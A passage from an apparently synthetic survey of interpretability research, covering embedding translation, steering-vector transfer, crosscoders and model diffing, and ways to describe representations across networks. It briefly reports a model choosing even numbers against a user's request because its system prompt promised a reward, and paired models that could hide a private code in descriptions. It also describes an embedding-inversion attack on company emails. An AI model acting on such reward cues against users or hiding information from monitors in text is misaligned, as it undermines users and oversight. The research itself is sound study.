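Every map described so far was trained on pairs of activations for the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that a map can sometimes be learned without such pairs. They worked with text embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that a search engine can find similar texts.

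The shape of a set of points can be enough to match it to another set. Suppose one model places three texts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and another places them at (5, 5), (5, 6) and (2, 5), but nobody knows which text is which in the second model. In both sets, the distances between the points are 1, 3 and 3.16, and only one way of pairing the points preserves all of them. Jha and colleagues had a harder task, because each model processed different texts. No point in one set had a counterpart in the other, so they had to match the overall shapes of the two sets.

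Their method, vec2vec, uses a shared latent space, an intermediate set of coordinates for both models. To translate a vector x from model 1 to model 2, it calculates

F₁(x) = D₂(S(E₁(x)))

where E₁ is a small network that takes model 1's vectors into the shared space, S is a network used in both directions, and D₂ converts the result into model 2's coordinates. A corresponding function F₂ translates in the other direction. Training combines four losses:

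- The adversarial loss uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell translated vectors from real ones. The translator learns to make them indistinguishable, both in model 2's coordinates and in the shared space.
- The reconstruction loss requires D₁(S(E₁(x))) to be close to x, so that a vector survives a trip into the shared space and back.
- The cycle loss requires F₂(F₁(x)) to be close to x, so that translating a vector to the other model and back returns the original.
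- The preservation loss requires F₁(x) · F₁(y) to be close to x · y, so that similar texts stay similar.

With the adversarial loss alone, the translator could turn a text about dogs into a realistic vector for a text about taxes. The cycle loss would not prevent this if the reverse translation made the opposite mistake. The preservation loss makes such mix-ups harder because it requires the dog text to keep its similarity to every other text. When Jha and colleagues removed either the cycle loss or the preservation loss, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to 0%.

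A translated vector counted as correct if the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the other model belonged to the same text. For models built on different pretrained networks, accuracy was between 82% and 100%, compared with 0% without translation. Some models built on the same network, BERT, needed no translation. For example, the untranslated vectors of GTE and Stella already matched 100% of the time.

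Training was unreliable, however. For a pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Jha and colleagues therefore reported the best of several runs. Measuring accuracy requires paired texts, so someone without them could not choose the best run this way. The method also needs a lot of data. It was 81% accurate with 50,000 vectors from one of the models, but only 1% with 10,000.

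The translators' accuracy stayed high on tweets, although they had been trained on web searches and Wikipedia text. On medical records, accuracy fell to between 1% and 60% for models built on different networks. For translations to or from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

The translations contain enough information to be a privacy risk. Jha and colleagues translated vectors of 50 company emails into the space of a known model and reconstructed text from them. GPT-4o judged that, for some pairs of models, the reconstructed text revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails.

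Jha and colleagues see their results as evidence for a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks with the same objective and kind of data share a universal structure that can be learned without paired examples. They tested only the final vectors of models that had learned to place similar texts close together, and these are probably easier to translate than a language model's hidden layers. They also trained a new shared space for each pair of models, so they did not find one space that fits all of them. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) is a later version that uses linear transformations.

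### Controls and missing abilities

A transferred steering vector can make a model use an ability it already has, but there is little evidence that it can add a new one. A vector from Gemma 2B made Gemma 9B answer in French because the 9B model had already learned French.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, studied this difference for step-by-step reasoning. They gave a source model the same problems with two prompts, one asking only for the answer and one asking for reasoning first. They calculated the difference in activations at each layer, mapped it linearly into a model of another size and added it to that model's activations while it responded to the answer-only prompt. The table shows the share of GSM8K's word problems that the receiving model solved.

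| Receiving model | Source of the vector | Answer-only prompt | Answer-only prompt with vector | Step-by-step prompt, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Gemma 2B solved only 13.3% of the problems even when told to reason step by step, yet its vector raised the 9B model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%. The 2B model could not have supplied the skill, so the 9B model must already have had it. In the other direction, the 9B model's vector barely helped the 2B model. In all four cases, the vector helped slightly less than a step-by-step prompt did.

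Balasubramanian and colleagues also calculated vectors from the difference between a base model and its post-trained version. A vector from Qwen3 4B raised the base Qwen3 14B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. This doesn't show that the vector can replace post-training, because the researchers tested all the models without their usual chat format and limited answers to 4,096 tokens. Under these conditions, the post-trained 14B model scored lower than the post-trained 4B model, which reached 75.6%. With Gemma 3 4B, a transferred vector raised the score only from 15.5% to 17.4%, while the post-trained version scored 62.0%. The researchers also report gains between model families, but describe those experiments as preliminary.

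Steering within a single model has a similar limit. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used vectors that represent tasks, such as naming the category a word belongs to. Across 12 tasks and six models, the vectors worked best on tasks that a model could already do fairly well without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) concludes that no steering method can work at a layer where the model does not yet represent the concept.

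It is hard to tell in advance whether an ability is dormant or missing. A model that fails with every prompt researchers have tried may still respond to a vector, as the base version of Qwen3 14B did on some of the mathematics problems. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction between dormant and missing abilities does not fully explain which abilities transferred. They expect that adding a missing ability would require substantial changes to the model's weights.

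## Can one set of features describe several networks?

An affine map can translate activations from one network to another, but it doesn't break them down into features. Researchers can instead train one dictionary of features on several networks at once. If each entry corresponds to something that all the networks encode, the dictionary describes what they have in common. But some entries may result more from how researchers trained the dictionary than from what the networks encode.

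### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one dictionary for several networks or layers. With two networks, it works as follows:

1. Run the same text through networks A and B and record their activations, h_A and h_B, at one layer of each.
2. Multiply each activation vector by its own encoder matrix and combine the results into a single list of feature activations, f.
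3. Rebuild each network's activations from f, using a separate decoder for each network.
4. Adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce a loss that penalises reconstruction errors and feature activity.

As formulas, these steps are

f = ReLU(h_A W_A + h_B W_B + b)

ĥ_A = Σ_i f_i d_i,A + c_A

ĥ_B = Σ_i f_i d_i,B + c_B

L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

Here d_i,A and d_i,B are the directions of feature i in the two networks. They can differ, even in their number of coordinates, but f_i has the same value for both networks. The two directions count as one feature because they correspond to the same inputs.

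The lengths of the two directions show how much each network uses the feature. The relative decoder norm is

R_i = ‖d_i,A‖ / (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

Suppose the norms are 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. When the feature's activation is 2, it adds a vector of length 1.8 to A's reconstruction and one of length 0.2 to B's. R is 0.9, whereas a feature with equal norms has an R of 0.5. Whether 0.9 counts as exclusive to A depends on the cut-off, which is a convention. It would count under the 0.8 that Jiralerspong and Bricken use in one of their tests, but not under the 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues use in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

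Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups according to their relative norms in the two models. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model, and most of these were hard to interpret. Nearly all the rest were shared, and their directions in the two models were usually closely aligned. In a preliminary experiment with three models of different sizes, the early layers tended to share features across all three models, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model had less in common with those of the larger two.

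### Why the labels can be wrong

Crosscoders favour shared features because a dictionary can hold only a limited number of features. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty in each network that has it. Its net benefit is 6 if both networks have it but only 3 if one does. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, exclusive features can make up this difference only by being active on more inputs, so they often mix unrelated subjects. In the Claude models they studied, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Artificial data produced a similar gap when the dictionary had 1,024 features to represent 700 real ones, but not when it had 4,096 to represent 450.

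A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and label a shared feature as exclusive. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this can happen.

One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature's activation is always 1, a network contains it with strength s, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. The decoder norm d that minimises (s − d)² + λd is s − 0.2, or 0 if that would be negative. If the strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the norms are 0.8 and 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

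The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate feature for each model. A shared feature with a norm of 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two exclusive features with a norm of 1 each also add 2, so the penalty does not favor merging them.

BatchTopK sparsity reduces both problems by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the nk strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on decoder norms, weak directions no longer shrink to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the nk activations instead of one.

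To check the labels, Minder and colleagues measured how well supposedly chat-only features could explain the base model's activations. For each feature, they scaled its chat direction by the factor β that best fitted each model's activations, then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. A crosscoder trained with the original penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed a version of this test. Most of the chat-only features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The clean division into three groups therefore came partly from the penalty.

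The BatchTopK labels also predicted which features mattered to behaviour. The researchers added chat features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. At the start of a response, the half of the selected features whose norms were most weighted towards the chat model reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's own output by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. Over full responses, the whole dictionary reduced it by only 59%, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the models.

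### Reserving features for each network

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divide the dictionary in advance. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), some features connect only to network A, some only to network B, and the rest to both. Their main version has 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each network.

The design sets a reserved feature's norm in the other network to exactly zero, so the zero is not a finding about the networks. Training can fill the 6,554 places reserved for a model even if the model has far fewer features of its own.

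Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the DFC on artificial data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made 5% of them exclusive, half to each of two imaginary models. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed the second model's concepts through a random affine map. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two other kinds of crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, which were "exclusive" features that matched either a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits because they consider overlooking a dangerous feature worse than checking a harmless one.

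### Llama and Qwen, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

They then compared two pairs of real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

The models in each pair use different tokens, so the activations first had to be aligned. For example, one model may have a token for "1989" while the other has "198" and "9". The alignment program compares "1989" with "198", finds that they differ, and adds the next token to the shorter side. The texts now match, so the program keeps the activations for the last token on each side, "1989" and "9". The last token's activations can include information from earlier tokens through attention. The alignment worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts in both pairs, and most failures involved chats with emoji or unusual punctuation.

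The crosscoders trained on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half the text came from web pages and half from chats. A language model described each feature and flagged potentially harmful ones. The researchers tested promising features by adding them to or subtracting them from the activations of the model being studied.

| Exclusive feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
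|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen | Pro-government statements about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer instead of a refusal |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce song lyrics, mostly invented |
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | DeepSeek | Pro-government statements | Less censorship |

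The DFC also found narrower features in Qwen for official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. A standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the party feature. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but they had not known about GPT-OSS's copyright refusals. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature from it, so the DeepSeek result adds less evidence than it seems to.

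Most of the features labelled as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the method as a way to screen for differences that researchers must then verify. The page also reports results from five training runs, three with different random seeds and two with smaller reserved sections. The party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower Chinese political features in only two or three.

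### Measuring exclusivity

To check exclusivity without the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an affine map between the two models and used it to transfer each feature's direction. They steered one model with the original direction and the other with the mapped one. A language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The DFC's reserved features received the maximum score of 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, while shared features from the two crosscoders had almost the same scores. All the political features in the Llama–Qwen comparison scored 5.

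A high score can also mean that the map failed. One feature received a score of 5 because it made Llama write about floating islands, while its mapped version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", but Qwen can presumably write about floating islands too. The formula for the mapped direction also includes the map's bias, which Chen and colleagues left out when transferring steering vectors. A large bias could make features look more exclusive than they are.

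Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They limit this claim to representations and do not argue that Llama failed to learn the concept. Steering results support a difference in behaviour, since the party feature strongly affected Qwen and had almost no effect in Llama.

### Steering through shared features

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared part of the dictionary by using it to transfer the flattery (or sycophancy) vector mentioned earlier from Llama to Qwen. They had calculated this vector without the crosscoder, and its cosine similarity with the closest feature in the dictionary was only 0.38. To transfer it, they proceeded as follows:

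1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama directions are most similar to the vector.
2. Take the same features' directions in Qwen.
3. Average these directions, weighting each by its similarity to the vector in step 1.
4. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

Before rescaling, the formula is

v_Qwen = Σ_i w_i d_i,Qwen / Σ_i w_i

where w_i is the cosine similarity between the vector and feature i in Llama. With two features, weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and Qwen directions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result is (0.75, 0.25).

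The transferred vector made Qwen's sample replies sycophantic in much the same way as Llama's. This is good evidence that the paired directions have related effects, because the dictionary had not been trained on this vector. But a different dictionary could divide the same region of activation space into other features and still transfer the vector, so the result doesn't show that these ten features are the natural components of sycophancy.

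### A shared dictionary for image models

A crosscoder combines both networks' activations before calculating its features, so an active feature need not be detectable in each network alone. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder task. At each training step, they chose one network at random, calculated the features from its activations alone and used those features to rebuild the activations of every network. For a chosen network i, the loss is

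L = Σ_j ‖A_j − f(A_i) D_j‖

where A_j is the table of network j's activations, f(A_i) is the table of features calculated from network i, and D_j is network j's decoder.

Researchers trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three image models: DinoV2, which learned without labels; SigLIP, which learned from captions; and ViT, which learned to classify photographs. Features calculated from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others. The features included colours, curves, dog faces and groups of animals.

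More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. But a feature could respond to dogs in one model and to an equal number of cars in another, so the researchers also measured how often each feature was active in all three models for the same part of an image. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened 50% to 80% of the times the feature was active in a given model. The proportion declined gradually for less important features, and some features were active almost only in DinoV2, including ones for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes.

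Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each model. Only 38% of the universal dictionary's features for ViT had a counterpart in ViT's own SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The figures were 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP. The researchers suggest that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But to support this, one would also need to know how well the features of two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model match.

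### Matching separate dictionaries

If networks share features, dictionaries trained separately should also resemble each other. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one language model's SAE with the feature in another model's SAE whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then compared how the paired features' decoder directions were arranged in the two SAEs. If "Monday" is close to "Tuesday" and far from "anger" in one dictionary, for example, the same should be true in the other.

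For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the similarity was 0.70 on SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards directions with little variation, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. On RSA, which compares distances between features, it was only 0.195, compared with close to zero for random pairings. The dictionaries were therefore much more similar in linear relations than in distances, much as the image and language models in earlier experiments shared neighbours but not distances.

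These scores describe only the features that matched well. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or shared no top keyword, and cases where several features had the same counterpart. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The models also had to use the same tokenizer, and the main comparisons were between closely related models, such as two sizes of Gemma.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

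The most serious objection to treating a dictionary as a list of a network's features is that two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same match with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

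Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features per SAE, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the missing features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

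Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. SAEs with the older penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Limiting the number of active features makes a crosscoder's labels more accurate, but the TopK result suggests it may also make the dictionary depend more on the seed.

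One reply is that better training can make dictionaries more consistent. *Position* (2025), which argues for consistency as a standard test of SAEs, reports a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable settings. This score is an average similarity, so it is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's percentages. If 60% of features matched perfectly and 40% had a similarity of only 0.5, the average would be 0.80.

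More data also helps features converge, but an SAE can reconstruct well before its features have stabilized. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although even the smallest amount gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. They proved that the features converge with more data under certain conditions, including that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features.

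*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that a set of features might not be unique because different features can cover the same subspace. The paper describes an artificial test with 80 features spread across a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds consistently recovered the 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. One SAE might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might describe the same plane with (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of the work, unstable features in real SAEs also fall into reproducible subspaces and contribute little to reconstruction.

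Common and easily described features tend to be more stable than rare ones, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. This matters when comparing models, because the differences an auditor cares about may well be rare.

### Do the features belong to the networks or the tool?

The networks determine which activations occur together on the same text, and so what a shared dictionary has to reconstruct. The researchers' choice of dictionary size, sparsity and random seed affects how the dictionary divides those activations into features. For the same Qwen model, one run may produce a single feature for government propaganda, while another may produce separate features for Taiwan and Hong Kong.

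A feature is more likely to be a property of the networks if it recurs across seeds and settings, can be detected in each network separately, and has the expected effect when used for steering. The party-alignment feature in Qwen meets the first and third conditions. It is less certain that the feature is exclusive, because the DFC imposes exclusivity and the independent check relies on an imperfect map.

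A useful control for shared features would be to train another crosscoder on mismatched texts, pairing Llama's activations for one passage with Qwen's for an unrelated one. Any features that still looked shared would have to come from the tool or from properties common to almost all text. Repeating the normal training with several seeds would then show which of the remaining features are stable and which are only one way of dividing a stable subspace.

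## Can a representation be described without reference to any network?

A shared dictionary still needs a separate set of directions for every network it covers. A description that belongs to no particular network would have to leave those directions out and still be informative. A good candidate should pass three tests:

- The coordinate test: one can write the description down without using any network's coordinates.
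- The prediction test: it predicts what a network will do after somebody changes its activations.
- The use test: another network can work with it.

It is easy to pass some of the tests without passing all of them. A table of a network's inputs and outputs fails only the prediction test. A steering vector passes the prediction test but fails the coordinate test.

### Relative representations

One way to avoid coordinates is to describe each input by its similarity to other inputs. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. The relative representation of an input x is the list of cosine similarities between its activation vector e_x and the anchors' vectors e_1 to e_k:

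r(x) = (cos(e_x, e_1), cos(e_x, e_2), …, cos(e_x, e_k))

Suppose the anchors are photographs of a dog and a car, which a network represents as (1, 0) and (0, 1). It represents a third photograph as (3, 4), so that photograph's relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). A second network's vectors are the same but rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length. It represents the anchors as (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the third photograph as (−8, 6), which again gives a relative representation of (0.6, 0.8). A relative representation has one number per anchor, so its length is the same for networks of different widths.

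Stretching does change the list. If the first network's first coordinate were ten times as large, the photograph's relative representation would be (0.99, 0.13). Using too few anchors loses information. With anchors at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vectors (3, 4, 5) and (3, 4, −5) have the same relative representation.

Moschella and colleagues used the method for zero-shot stitching, which needs no trained map. They trained a classifier on relative representations from one text encoder, then applied it to relative representations from another. The table shows average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for four pretrained transformers. The middle column gives the scores for classifiers trained on ordinary activations.

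| Task | Own encoder, relative | Other encoder, ordinary activations | Other encoder, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 21.5 | 75.9 |
| Subject of an encyclopedia entry | 97.4 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| Positive or negative review | 85.1 | 49.6 | 72.4 |
| Star rating of a review | 48.9 | 19.0 | 33.2 |

The method also worked across languages, with English reviews and their machine translations as matching anchors. A classifier trained on English reviews scored 82.8 on Spanish reviews and 65.7 on Japanese, compared with 90.1 on English. When the anchors were matching sentences from Wikipedia instead, the results were about as good for Japanese and slightly worse for Spanish.

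Results for images were weaker. On ImageNet, classifiers scored 73 to 82 with their own encoder but only 31 to 62 with another. The drop was generally largest for classifiers trained on the one encoder whose dimensions outnumbered the anchors.

Relative representations pass the coordinate test for networks whose activations differ by a rotation, a reflection or a uniform scaling. They pass the use test only if the receiving layers have been trained to take them as input, since an existing classifier was trained on ordinary activations. Moschella and colleagues did not apply anything like the prediction test. With enough anchors, one could edit a relative representation and work out the direction of the corresponding activation vector, but not its length, which the cosine discards.

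### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction describes a network by a simpler causal model, with a few variables and rules for calculating them. The model is accurate if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory that also covers sparse autoencoders, activation steering and several other interpretability methods.

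Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a puzzle from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple causal model for this has three variables:

- B1: does the first pair match?
- B2: does the second pair match?
- C: do B1 and B2 have the same value?

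They also give a small network that solves the puzzle for pairs of numbers. Its first layer has four units:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2), h_2 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

h_3 = ReLU(x_3 − x_4), h_4 = ReLU(x_4 − x_3)

The sum u = h_1 + h_2 is the difference between the first two numbers, and v = h_3 + h_4 is the difference between the last two. The remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|u − v| − 0.99(u + v))

where 0 means "yes" and a positive number means "no". To test whether h_1 and h_2 correspond to B1, one can swap their activations between two inputs:

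1. Run the network on (4, 4, 7, 7). Both pairs match, and y is 0, so the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on (5, 2, 6, 1). Neither pair matches, and y is 0 again. Record h_1 = 3 and h_2 = 0.
3. Run it on (4, 4, 7, 7) again, but set h_1 to 3 and h_2 to 0.
4. Now u is 3 and v is 0, so y = 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, which means "no".

The causal model predicts this answer, because B1 is now false while B2 is still true. Each input gets a "yes" on its own, so the network cannot have copied the "no" from either. In general, the model fits if

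τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(M_ω(i))

for every permitted change i. N_i is the network after the change, M_ω(i) is the causal model after the corresponding change, and τ translates the network's state into values of the model's variables.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own units. In a network trained on this puzzle, Geiger and others found B1 and B2 only after rotating a layer's activations. MAS, the method that exchanged counts between recurrent networks, also swaps values in rotated activations, but between two networks.

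A causal model contains no coordinates, and its purpose is to predict the effects of swaps. The same model can also describe a second network, which addresses part of the use test, but each network needs its own map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this map may not be unique.

### Maps that do too much

Much depends on what kinds of map researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their theorem makes four further assumptions:

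- One could list all the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

If every input produces a different activation vector, that vector identifies the input. An unrestricted map can therefore work like an enormous lookup table. It can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself and output activations that make the later layers give the required answer.

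Such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. When the map was a flexible neural network, 100% of swaps had the predicted result in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training.

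Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They think a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm explains little about the network, and that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this reply, since their flexible map failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task.

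The reply does not specify how new the inputs must be. The flexible maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so they would have passed on an ordinary test set. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it works equally well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned.

### Extracting a program

Program extraction replaces a network with an automaton or a piece of code. Suppose a recurrent network reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. Its hidden vectors fall into two clusters, "even" and "odd". A one moves the vector to the other cluster, and a zero keeps it in the same cluster. These rules form an automaton with two states, which a single line of code can implement.

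The program contains no coordinates. It predicts that moving the hidden vector to the other cluster halfway through will reverse the answer. Another network could learn from the program's outputs or, with suitable weights, carry out its steps.

In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted automata from recurrent networks by running chosen sequences through them. Their algorithm builds an automaton that fits the network's outputs, looks for sequences on which the outputs of the two differ, and corrects the automaton. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues converted small recurrent networks into state machines and then into short Python programs, succeeding on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

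Scale is the main obstacle. An automaton needs a separate state for every situation it must distinguish, so tracking 20 independent yes-or-no facts takes more than a million states. Code can be much shorter, but someone has to find it. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program synthesis to attention, which is only one part of a transformer.

A program can also give the right outputs without describing the network's steps. The line of code (a + b) mod 59 gives the same answers as both the clock and the pizza networks, but it doesn't predict what happens when someone changes the networks' activations. A program can pass the prediction test only if its intermediate values correspond to something inside the network, which again raises the question of which maps to allow.

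### Describing activations in words

A description in ordinary language contains no coordinates, and any language model can read it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to translate activations into text and back. The verbalizer V receives one activation vector h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R reads only this description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises

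L = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z written by V(h)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The quality of the result is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h_mean‖²

It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it recovers every vector perfectly.

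Both parts start as copies of the model under study. Training was unstable at first, so the researchers first fine-tuned the copies on text summaries written by another model. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

The two parts could develop a private code, because the loss does not require the text to mean what it appears to mean. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. To look for a hidden code in the final versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

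They also tested whether editing a description could change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". In the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed vectors from the original and edited descriptions and used the difference to steer the model. It wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

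That edit contained the new rhyme, so it might just have made those words more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd numbers more common, and this vector worked better than a random one.

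Natural language autoencoders therefore pass the prediction test in some cases, but their descriptions are unreliable about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training.

The words are independent of any network, but the two translators depend on the model because both began as copies of it. The translators seem to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, though the researchers did not study this carefully.

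A small experiment in 2026 tested whether a verbalizer can describe features from an unrelated model. A linear map moved 45 sparse autoencoder directions from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's verbalizer described the mapped directions, Qwen's own verbalizer described the originals, and a text embedding model measured how similar the descriptions were. On average, the cosine similarity between the two descriptions of the same feature was 0.16 higher than between descriptions of different features, or 0.21 higher when the mapped directions were mixed with Gemma's average activation. Some meanings shifted. For example, a feature for food and recipes became one for preparing mushrooms.

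This experiment covered one pair of models and used a linear map to move each feature between them. A stricter version of the use test would transfer only a text description. Qwen's verbalizer would describe Qwen's activation for a passage, and Gemma's reconstructor would turn that description into a vector. If this vector were closer to Gemma's activation for the same passage than to Gemma's activations for other passages on the same subject, the text alone would have carried the information.

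### Natural latents

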